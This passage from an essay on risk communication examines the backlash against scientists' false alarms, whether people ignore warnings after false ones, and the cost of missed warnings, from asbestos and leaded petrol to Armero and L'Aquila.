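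The USGS changed how it warned people. In January 1983 another large swarm of earthquakes reminded scientists of the ones before the eruption of Mount St Helens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, the scientists came close to raising the notice to the second level. The following year the USGS abolished the three levels. Hill describes the new system as a choice between a warning and no warning, which ruled out a mild notice like the one in 1982. The timing suggests that the anger at Mammoth Lakes contributed to the change, although the agency may have had other reasons.

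During renewed unrest in 1989, a frustrated local official asked for more guidance short of a full warning. Hill and his colleagues devised a five-letter code, which the press and public misunderstood, and replaced it in 1997 with a four-colour one. The new code worked well when strong unrest began a month later.

Later in the 1980s, the USGS wrote a pamphlet telling people how to prepare for an eruption of Mount Shasta, in northern California. The pamphlet made clear that the mountain showed no sign of becoming active. The Los Angeles Times' *Communities Near Mt. Shasta Feel Shock Waves Over Volcano Notice* reported that the agency still hesitated to release it, apparently in part because of Mammoth Lakes. This is the clearest sign in any of the five cases that a backlash made scientists more reluctant to inform people of a danger.

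### The Arctic ozone hole that did not form

In January 1992 a research aircraft measured the highest levels of chlorine monoxide ever found in the Arctic polar vortex, the mass of cold air that circles the pole in winter. A NASA satellite confirmed the readings. Chlorine monoxide comes mainly from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, and it helps destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

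According to a history published by NASA (2023), some of the researchers wanted to wait until the expedition ended in two months before going public. By then, a hole could already have exposed millions of people to extra ultraviolet light. In 1989, ozone researchers had followed a rule of leaving anything they were still arguing about out of press releases, but this time their leaders set the rule aside.

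On 3 February Michael Kurylo of NASA and James Anderson of Harvard told reporters that an ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere was "increasingly likely" and that 30% of the ozone there could be lost by March. Kurylo said everyone should be alarmed, and Anderson called for faster controls on CFCs. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out. On 11 February President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline for ending almost all American production from 2000 to the end of 1995.

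Then the weather turned unusually warm. The chemistry that destroys ozone needs icy clouds, which form only in extreme cold. In February, chlorine monoxide fell to less than half its January level. The newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News put the final ozone loss at about 10%. On 30 April, NASA announced that no ozone hole had formed.

The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf and singled out Kurylo. *The Wall Street Journal* called the reversal a blow to the agency's credibility, and Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) described a Senate "spooked by NASA". Senator Al Gore and others had spoken of a hole over Kennebunkport, where Bush had his summer home, and critics mocked NASA for predicting one, though it never had.

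Other government scientists also criticised NASA. Melvyn Shapiro of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said that the ozone issue was about money, and later apologised to colleagues who felt he had attacked their integrity. His colleague David Hofmann thought NASA should have said that 1992 might be a freak year, because Mount Pinatubo had erupted in 1991 and volcanic particles can speed up ozone loss. That criticism seems fair whether or not a hole had formed.

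Brysse and colleagues argue that the affair made NASA more cautious. Their evidence is a spokesman's remark that the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". But the NASA history places the remark before the April announcement, when some members of the team wanted an interim report on the newer, reassuring data. The spokesman defended the first warning as justified by the January readings, and he was declining to correct it early rather than promising to be slower with the next warning.

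There is little other evidence that NASA stopped speaking publicly about ozone loss. The following winter, it reported that ozone-destroying chlorine had lasted longer than in 1992, and in 2000 Kurylo publicly warned about a record ozone hole over Antarctica.

The Arctic eventually had the kind of winter he had feared. After a long cold spell in 2010–11, ozone there fell to its lowest recorded level, and NASA compared the loss to that in some Antarctic years. This confirmed the chemistry behind the 1992 warning, but the forecast for the spring of 1992 was still wrong.

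### The pandemic of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 flu appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009, and early reports from Mexico suggested that it might be very deadly. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that she expected the pandemic to be moderate.

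Under WHO's rules, its 2009 declaration of an H1N1 flu pandemic depended on how widely the virus was spreading, not how many people it killed. Some governments had contracts that required them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a false pandemic and brought the matter before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. In June 2010 the Assembly accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without justification. It also criticised their secrecy. WHO had refused to name the experts on its emergency committee, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. That month the *British Medical Journal* reported that some scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic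 guidance had also done paid work for drug companies.

WHO had asked a committee of outside experts to review its response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had reviewed the 1976 programme three decades earlier. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It faulted WHO for keeping the names secret and for making its definitions of pandemic phases needlessly complicated. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

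Unlike the swine flu of 1976, this virus spread around the world. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012 a team led by CDC researchers estimated the true number at between 151,700 and 575,400, with about 80% of the deaths among people under 65. By that measure the declaration was not a false alarm. Critics had a better case that the response was too large, since a typical flu season also kills several hundred thousand people, although most of them are old.

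In 2013 WHO issued new guidance that simplified the phases and told countries to base their response on their own assessment of the risk. Some observers think the criticism also made WHO slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. That is plausible but hard to show. In internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, officials worried about other things, such as angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

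### Careers, budgets and trust

A false alarm clearly interrupted only one of the five careers, Sencer's, and he recovered. He became New York City's health commissioner in 1982, and the CDC's museum now bears his name. Kurylo, who was already running NASA's atmospheric research when he gave the warning, was still speaking for the agency on ozone eight years later. Robert Watson, his predecessor in that job, moved to a White House post in 1993. Allègre became France's education minister, and Tazieff also joined a French government, where he was responsible for preventing natural disasters. Hill stayed at the USGS for the rest of his life, and WHO's member states gave Chan a second term in 2012. A threat to bomb someone's car is still serious, but these cases suggest that senior scientists who stay silent to protect their careers may be overestimating the danger. A junior researcher might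 not have recovered so easily.

There is even less sign that agencies lost funding as punishment. The quarrel on Guadeloupe led to more money for monitoring volcanoes, according to SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique*. The USGS set up nine new sites at Mammoth Lakes to measure ground tilt, according to its *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera*. NASA had to cut its planned system of Earth-observing satellites from $11 billion to less than $8 billion during the 1990s, but the White House and Congress had begun pressing for savings before the ozone warning became an embarrassment. WHO cut staff in 2011, when the financial crisis had reduced its income. Other people bore most of the financial cost of the false alarms, including the taxpayers who paid for unused vaccine and the traders of Basse-Terre.

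Trust took longest to recover where the warning had disrupted people's lives. In 2008, more than thirty years after the evacuation on Guadeloupe, Beauducel and Besson still listed regaining the population's confidence as a priority for the observatory. Most residents of Mammoth Lakes accepted that the hazard was real only after more than a decade of meetings and further earthquakes. NASA's embarrassment seems to have been briefer. It fed a wider campaign against ozone science, which the *Science* article *The ozone backlash* described soon afterwards, but the 1995 deadline stayed in place. By August 1993 *The New York Times* was celebrating the success of the controls on CFCs. NASA's warning may have done so little lasting harm because few people had lost anything as a result of it.

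All five cases are famous because of the backlash, so they can't show how often a false alarm causes one. The same is true of the IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The notice about the asteroid 2024 YR4 proved false within a month and caused no comparable outcry, and a history of scientists punished for false alarms would probably leave it out. Five backlashes would be a high rate if agencies had raised ten false alarms on this scale, but only 1% if they had raised five hundred. Measuring the rate fairly would require starting with a complete list of warnings, such as every hazard notice the USGS has issued under the Disaster Relief Act of 1974, and then finding which ones led to a backlash.

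## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Shanklin's "crying wolf principle" is a good reason for restraint only if false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Most of the direct evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. False alarms seem to weaken people's response in some settings, but probably less than many forecasters fear.

Forecasters usually measure false alarms by the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put it at 74% for American tornado warnings over the previous five years, so a tornado touched down in the warned area before the warning expired only about one time in four. The ratio leaves out the days when forecasters rightly issued no warning, so it can be very high even if false alarms are rare.

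### Tornado warnings

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory and described the results in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. But people who have become less afraid of tornadoes may still go down to the cellar when they hear a warning.

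In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength. But the figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Forecasters may also give more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to detect, and those tornadoes could be deadlier for other reasons.

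Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in 17 places, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked people what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter. If one county's ratio was ten percentage points higher than another's, its residents' odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

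The researchers urge caution about this result. Each place had only one false-alarm ratio, so the survey compares 17 places rather than 804 independent households. The storms also differed. Tulsa and Denver had no tornado at all, while Riley County in Kansas had one in the second-strongest category, and people there may have sheltered because they could see it coming.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The share of local warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens. But where these people lived, an average of about 87% of warnings were false alarms, and for some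 30% of respondents, all of them were. With so few respondents in places where warnings were usually right, the surveys could easily have missed an effect.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found signs of a cry-wolf effect. Where the false alarm ratio was higher, people thought false alarms were more common. People who thought this trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to a future warning. The warning was hypothetical, though, and people do not always do what they say in a survey they would do.

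### Leaving home for nothing

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, in the summer of 1996. They found little sign that a needless evacuation order made people ignore the next one, even though evacuating is a much greater burden than spending twenty minutes in a cellar. According to LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, residents preferred to judge the risk for themselves, less because they resented false alarms than because they felt that official orders ignored their personal circumstances.

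LeClerc also cites a review of hurricane evacuations by Earl Baker, who concluded that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. A minority may still stay behind, which could put them in danger, and other researchers have met residents who gave past false alarms as a reason for staying at home.

### An experiment with road salt

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, avoided this problem by controlling the false alarms in an experiment. They asked students to manage a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

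Most of the students received advice from a computer, which recommended salt at a different probability for each group. All the groups faced the same 18 freezing nights. LeClerc gives the results for 354 students:

| Computer advised salt at | Times it advised salt | False alarm ratio | Freezes it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
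| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust was lowest in the group with the most false alarms. But students followed the advice most closely in the two middle groups, not in the group with the fewest false alarms. At 40%, the advice did not influence their decisions, possibly because it had missed so many freezes.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions among students who saw only the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that warning slightly less often increases trust. However, it covered only a narrow range of false alarm ratios, and people might well trust a system that was wrong 5% of the time much more than one that was wrong 60% of the time.

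Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better. When the computer gave advice at the correct threshold of 20%, adding the probability raised average trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although this difference was only marginally significant. It also reduced the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect use of the information would have reduced that cost to $920, so adding the probability eliminated nearly half of the excess cost.

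*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports a similar result from two experiments. People understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included a probability than when it only outlined the area at risk.

False alarms can still affect people's decisions even when a forecast states a probability. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic weather forecasts to play games for money. Those who experienced false alarms made worse decisions in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

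Showing people a low probability can also make them less likely to act when they should. In earlier versions of the road-salt experiment, LeClerc found that students who saw a 17 to 23% chance of freezing salted less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature, even though salting was the better choice. This is a serious problem for warnings of catastrophe, where a probability well below 17% may justify action.

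### Why the studies disagree

People are poor judges of how often warnings prove false. Trainor and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of the people they interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Lim and colleagues found that people estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false, less than half the true figure, and that these estimates did not correlate with the actual percentage where they lived.

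If residents do not know the local false alarm ratio, it is unclear how it could change what they do. They might react to their experience without keeping count, as people can come to distrust an unreliable car without knowing how often it has broken down. Or the ratio might just reflect something else about the area that affects their behavior. Only Ripberger and colleagues found that people's beliefs followed the actual ratio, so the surveys disagree about whether residents notice it, which is supposed to be the first step in how false alarms reduce trust.

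People also mean different things by a false alarm. About 41% of those interviewed by Trainor and colleagues described a reasonable warning that did not come true, such as one for a storm that changed course. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some thought forecasters had lied. Near misses and plain mistakes both count as false alarms in the official figures, but a tornado that passes just outside the warned area may frighten people nearby into taking the next warning more seriously.

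People can also mistake a correct warning for a false one. French flood alerts cover a whole department, an area that may contain hundreds of towns, so people in a town that stays dry may think the alert was wrong. *VigiFlood* (2020) reports that about 18% of people in a small survey became less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert. That share fell after they played a game about how the alerts work.

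A false alarm may do less harm when people understand why it happened. LeClerc summarises research linking car drivers' tolerance of false alarms to their ability to recognise the cause. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency for the same reason. Yet when Trainor and colleagues did their research, the National Weather Service had no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

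Many people don't seem to resent false alarms. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People may describe themselves as more responsive than they are, but these answers suggest that the public has not stopped listening to warnings.

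Failing to take shelter can have other causes than distrust. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The local forecasting office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day. The survivors had followed the danger closely, but many of them, especially in manufactured homes, had nowhere safe to go. (Anyone who ignored the warnings and died is missing from the interviews.)

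People can also tire of warnings that are accurate. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracks the movements of 17 million mobile devices during more than 3,000 air raid alerts. People responded much less as the war went on, even where the alerts were more informative. The response faded fastest where people had recently spent the most time under alert. The researchers call this alert fatigue, and estimate that 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

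People may also have tired of warnings during the wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, used data from 580,000 phones and found that the number connected to local towers fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alert. The first alert of the next day had no visible effect overall. The fires were real and killed 137 people, so false alarms can't explain the difference. Researchers who count only warnings and responses could easily mistake this fatigue for a cry-wolf effect.

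### Missed events cost trust too

An assessor who stays silent to protect their credibility may lose it anyway if the danger turns out to be real. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the National Weather Service. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) argues that missed eruptions damage trust more than false alarms do. It supports this with a few famous disasters. This is weak evidence because a missed eruption that killed nobody would attract little attention.

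According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings, which reduced false alarms but meant they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons thought the change had merit because he and Sutter had found a link between false alarms and deaths. If that link is mostly due to other differences between areas, the change could lead to more deaths.

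*Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, accepts that the existence of the cry-wolf effect is still debatable, but argues that the thresholds forecasters use in practice make sense only if one takes the effect into account. This may be a good description of why forecasters hold back warnings, but it is not evidence that they are right to do so.

### Warnings that come once in a generation

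We can use the earlier example to estimate how much a cry-wolf effect should raise the warning threshold. In that example, a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1%. Suppose the assessor will later warn of another danger that is 10% likely to be real. If one unit is the harm from a false alarm and everyone heeds the later warning, it will on average prevent 9.9 units of harm and cause 0.9 units, a net gain of 9 units.

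If a false alarm today makes a tenth of the public ignore the later warning, society loses a tenth of those 9 units. The total loss from today's false alarm is then 1.9 units instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 1.9/(1.9 + 99), or about 1.9%. If the distrust lasts through ten such warnings, the total loss is 10 units and the threshold is about 9%.

The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how long distrust lasts, because a town may hear ten tornado warnings in a few years, while ten serious asteroid warnings could take centuries. Trainor and colleagues list the duration of distrust among the questions their survey could not answer. The cases in the previous section are mixed. Distrust lasted for decades on Guadeloupe, but the swine flu fiasco of 1976 did not stop millions of Americans from accepting another swine flu vaccine in 2009, although many of them were too young to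 remember the first.

In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, Japan's meteorological agency issued its first advisory that a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough had become more likely than usual, though still unlikely. The advisory ended a week later with no such earthquake. ABC News' *Japan ends 'megaquake' special caution week after finding no immediate risk* described people stocking up on food and some coastal towns closing their beaches. But Ohtani and Hayashi found in an internet survey that the advisory had little effect on how well people prepared (*Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*).

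This was the first advisory of its kind, so earlier false ones can't explain the weak response. If people also respond weakly to the next one, researchers would need to compare the two responses before attributing the second to a cry-wolf effect.

The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group's *Japan's megaquake alert aftermath* (2024) asks how many megaquake advisories can pass without a great earthquake before people stop listening. If each advisory had a 0.5% chance of being followed by a great earthquake, it would take about 140 advisories for the chance of at least one such earthquake to exceed 50%. People in tornado country see roughly one warning in four come true, which may help restore their trust after the other three, but nobody would live long enough to see Japan's advisories confirmed in that way.

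The cry-wolf effect may be weaker for slow dangers. The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study learned each morning whether the advice had been right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on a warning about the year 2100. The main audience for such warnings is also governments, which have staff who can ask why a warning failed. The evidence on explained false alarms loosely suggests that governments should therefore be more forgiving than a family woken by a siren. But a government that has spent billions on a false alarm may be much less willing to spend that much again.

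Tornado warnings in the United States also come from a single agency, so people know whose record to judge. Warnings about chemicals, epidemics and the climate come from many scientists and bodies. An epidemiologist's false alarm might make people doubt only that epidemiologist, or it might make them doubt climate scientists as well. The weather studies can't show which happens. If doubt does spread this way, every assessor has a reason to worry about the others' false alarms.

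## What have missed warnings cost, and who was blamed?

Missed warnings have killed far more people than any of the false alarms described so far, yet few of those who missed them faced consequences. The main exceptions followed sudden disasters that struck soon after someone had told the public not to worry.

Much of the evidence on slower disasters comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report with fourteen histories of hazards that governments had once considered harmless. A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added others, including leaded petrol. (Hansen and Tickner's chapter on false alarms is in the second volume.)

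### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble to control the dust. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked his account of the nine deaths. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

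By 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British officials did not complete a proper study until 1930, when they found scarring of the lungs in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry. The 1931 rules that followed were the first in the world, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year and can develop after only months of exposure. Britain's ban took effect in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

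Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which made the danger easy to dismiss. Studies of sick workers measured the effect of dust from decades earlier, and factories were usually cleaner by the time the results came out, so managers could say the problem was over. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had improved again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Even an honest assessor can wrongly conclude that the danger has passed, as Murray seems to have done in 1906.

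Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would probably cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases. Asbestos also had benefits, such as fireproofing and better brakes, but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, so much of the later harm came with little extra benefit.

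Companies and their insurers eventually paid some of the costs. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. Turner Brothers, a British manufacturer that had paid some workers' widows £1 a week, made arrangements in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion. Officials faced milder consequences. In the 1970s the parliamentary ombudsman severely criticised the factory inspectors for failing to enforce the 1931 rules at a plant in Yorkshire, and the government responded by appointing another inquiry.

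Courts have found it hard to hold individuals responsible for harm that develops this slowly. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced Stephan Schmidheiny, a former owner of the asbestos-cement company Eternit, to 16 years in prison. Italy's highest court threw out the conviction in 2014 because too much time had passed. Another court convicted him in 2023 over 392 deaths, and he appealed.

### Leaded petrol

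In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound could stop petrol from igniting too early in the engine. The chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the reply from Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist. He was confident that the average street would be practically free of lead, but admitted he had no experimental data.

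About a dozen workers soon died from making the compound, and in 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage attendants, and found "no good grounds" for a ban.

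The committee also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and said that research must continue. But the Public Health Service never did the research, and for the next 40 years the companies behind leaded petrol funded all the studies. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the product on the grounds that it was entirely safe, which the committee had never said.

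A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 may not have been cheap. Needleman and Gee stress that alcohol worked just as well, but Midgley, who had once promoted alcohol, put the cost of making it from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, several times the price of petrol. Independent research would have cost very little by comparison.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the lead industry's claim that the lead in people's bodies was natural. He and his colleagues showed that lead levels were about 600 times higher than before industrialization. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, and by 1995 American cars no longer used leaded petrol. Health was only part of the reason, because lead also ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors had decided to fit to meet new limits on other pollution.

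McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans were exposed to high levels of lead as small children. They put the total loss at 824,097,690 IQ points, which is much more precise than any such estimate can be. That is about 2.6 points for every person in the country. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes, but almost everyone born in the 1960s and 1970s took in harmful amounts from car exhaust, according to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

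Parents can't see a loss of a few IQ points, because they don't know what their child would have scored without the lead. But the effect on a whole population is large. IQ tests are designed to give an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If everyone loses 5 points, roughly the effect Needleman found in 1979, the share of people scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

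Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, defended leaded petrol at the 1925 conference and was still telling the Senate in 1966 that it posed no danger. He was never held to account, and none of the millions of people affected could have traced their own loss to his testimony.

### The people who warned and the companies that didn't listen

Henderson refused to join a study funded by General Motors and called for an unbiased investigation. Soon afterwards he lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil. Patterson lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked the head of his department to dismiss him. Geochemists later gave Patterson their highest honour.

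Both men were right, but critics attack a warning when it appears, and the evidence that would prove it right may take decades to arrive. A scientist who expects the same punishment whether a warning is true or false has no selfish reason to issue one, however strong the evidence.

In *Protecting early warners and late victims*, Cranor proposes extending whistleblower protections to scientists in this position. American law already protects federal employees who report a danger they reasonably believe is real, even if they turn out to be wrong. In the same chapter, a panel by David Gee lists scientists who suffered for giving early warnings, from John Snow on cholera to Patterson. Gee accepts that supporting such people might lead to more false alarms, and thinks this may be acceptable.

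The list is a poor guide to how often scientists suffer for being right. Gee notes that people recognise harassment more readily once the warning has proved correct, so scientists harassed over a false alarm are probably missing from it. One exception may be Árpád Pusztai, who lost his post after saying in 1998 that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society judged his study too flawed to support the claim.

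Le Menestrel and Rode find in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that in virtually all the cases, companies expected to make more money by carrying on. Weak liability rules left other people to pay for most of the harm. Companies could also fund studies that were likely to reassure, and keep asking for more research. Needleman recalls a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive, whatever the medical evidence showed, because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one man's memory of a conversation over a good deal of wine, but it fits what the company did.

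Profit doesn't explain everything. A president of Manville later said that managers at every level had been unwilling or unable to believe in the long-term consequences of asbestos. If he was right, the threat of lawsuits would have worked less well than economists might hope, because managers who believe a product is safe don't expect to be sued. Industries could be quick to warn of a hazard when it threatened their own income. French oyster farmers, for example, strongly supported restrictions on tributyltin, a boat-paint ingredient that was damaging their oysters.

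### Selected for being missed

Critics, including the toxicologist Robert Maynard in a review, object that these histories can't show how often regulators err, because the editors chose cases in which someone had missed a warning. The European Environment Agency says openly that every case in the 2001 volume is a false negative. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precaution, but found none they thought suitable. The 2013 volume calls this an "acknowledged gap", which Hansen and Tickner tried to fill by counting regulatory false positives.

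A fair measure would start from a complete list of warnings, as it would for the backlashes against false alarms. Deane's report, for example, named asbestos as one of four dusty trades under observation that year, so a historian could begin by finding out what became of the other three.

Most of the authors also took part in the disputes they describe. Greenberg helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, and Needleman's account includes his own study of lead in children's teeth. They know the evidence well, but they may remember it as clearer than it looked to others at the time.

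The objection does not affect the death tolls. In the formula for the warning threshold, the histories help to estimate L, the loss from a missed warning, but not so much p, the chance that a warning like Deane's is true.

### Armero, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless in late 1984. In October 1985 scientists published a map showing that an eruption could melt the ice and send mudflows through the town of Armero, as had happened in 1845. Some members of the Colombian congress accused them of scaremongering. Nobody could predict when the volcano would erupt, so evacuating the town might have meant keeping its people away for months, as the authorities on Guadeloupe had done in 1976.

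On the afternoon of 13 November, ash fell on Armero, and people heard messages over the radio and the church loudspeaker telling them to stay calm. The main eruption began just after nine that evening. The mudflows took almost two and a half hours to reach the town, where they killed about 20,000 people. Many of the victims could have walked to higher ground in that time.

In a 1990 review of the disaster, the American scientist Barry Voight concluded that the government had acted responsibly on the whole, but had been unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. In effect, officials were relying on a last-minute warning. Such a warning would almost certainly have been correct, because the eruption would already have started, but it had to reach a town at night during a storm. The disaster is the clearest case of people dying because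 officials feared a false alarm, though that fear was only one of several causes. The emergency plan was also unfinished, and officials were due to review it two days after the eruption.

At a mass funeral, mourners carried a sign saying that the government, not the volcano, had killed the victims. Their anger did not lead to a criminal trial like the one that followed the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy.

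### L'Aquila, 2009

By late March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months. Word then spread that Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon gas, expected a large one at Sulmona, a nearby town. It didn't come, and the authorities reported him for causing alarm. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, then arranged for leading scientists to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call that police recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

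Before the meeting his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax over a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong, because small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake and slightly raise the chance of one.

Six days later, in the early hours of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims usually went outside after a strong tremor but stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them.

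Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Much of the foreign press reported instead that Italy was trying scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. On 22 October 2012 a judge convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The supreme court upheld that decision a year later.

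An order to evacuate would have been hard to justify. Seismologists later put the chance of a large earthquake in the days after the meeting at well below 1%, and a cost-benefit study published in 2010 found that evacuation would not have been worthwhile. But even saying nothing would have been better than what De Bernardinis said. Officials could also have advised worried people in old stone houses to sleep elsewhere for a few nights, which a much lower probability would have justified because it would have cost far less than an evacuation.

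### The International Monetary Fund before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn of financial trouble. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined its work from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings of the coming crisis. The IMF had praised the American and British financial systems and recommended similar methods to other countries. Its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned in 2005 that banks and investors were taking hidden risks, but the IMF did little to follow up.

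The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that rich countries were unlikely to suffer a major financial crisis. They also found that staff had little incentive to disagree. Some senior staff thought expressing strongly contrary views could ruin their careers, and many felt unable to criticise the IMF's largest shareholders. Staff also saw that colleagues who kept to the accepted view were not penalised even when it proved wrong.

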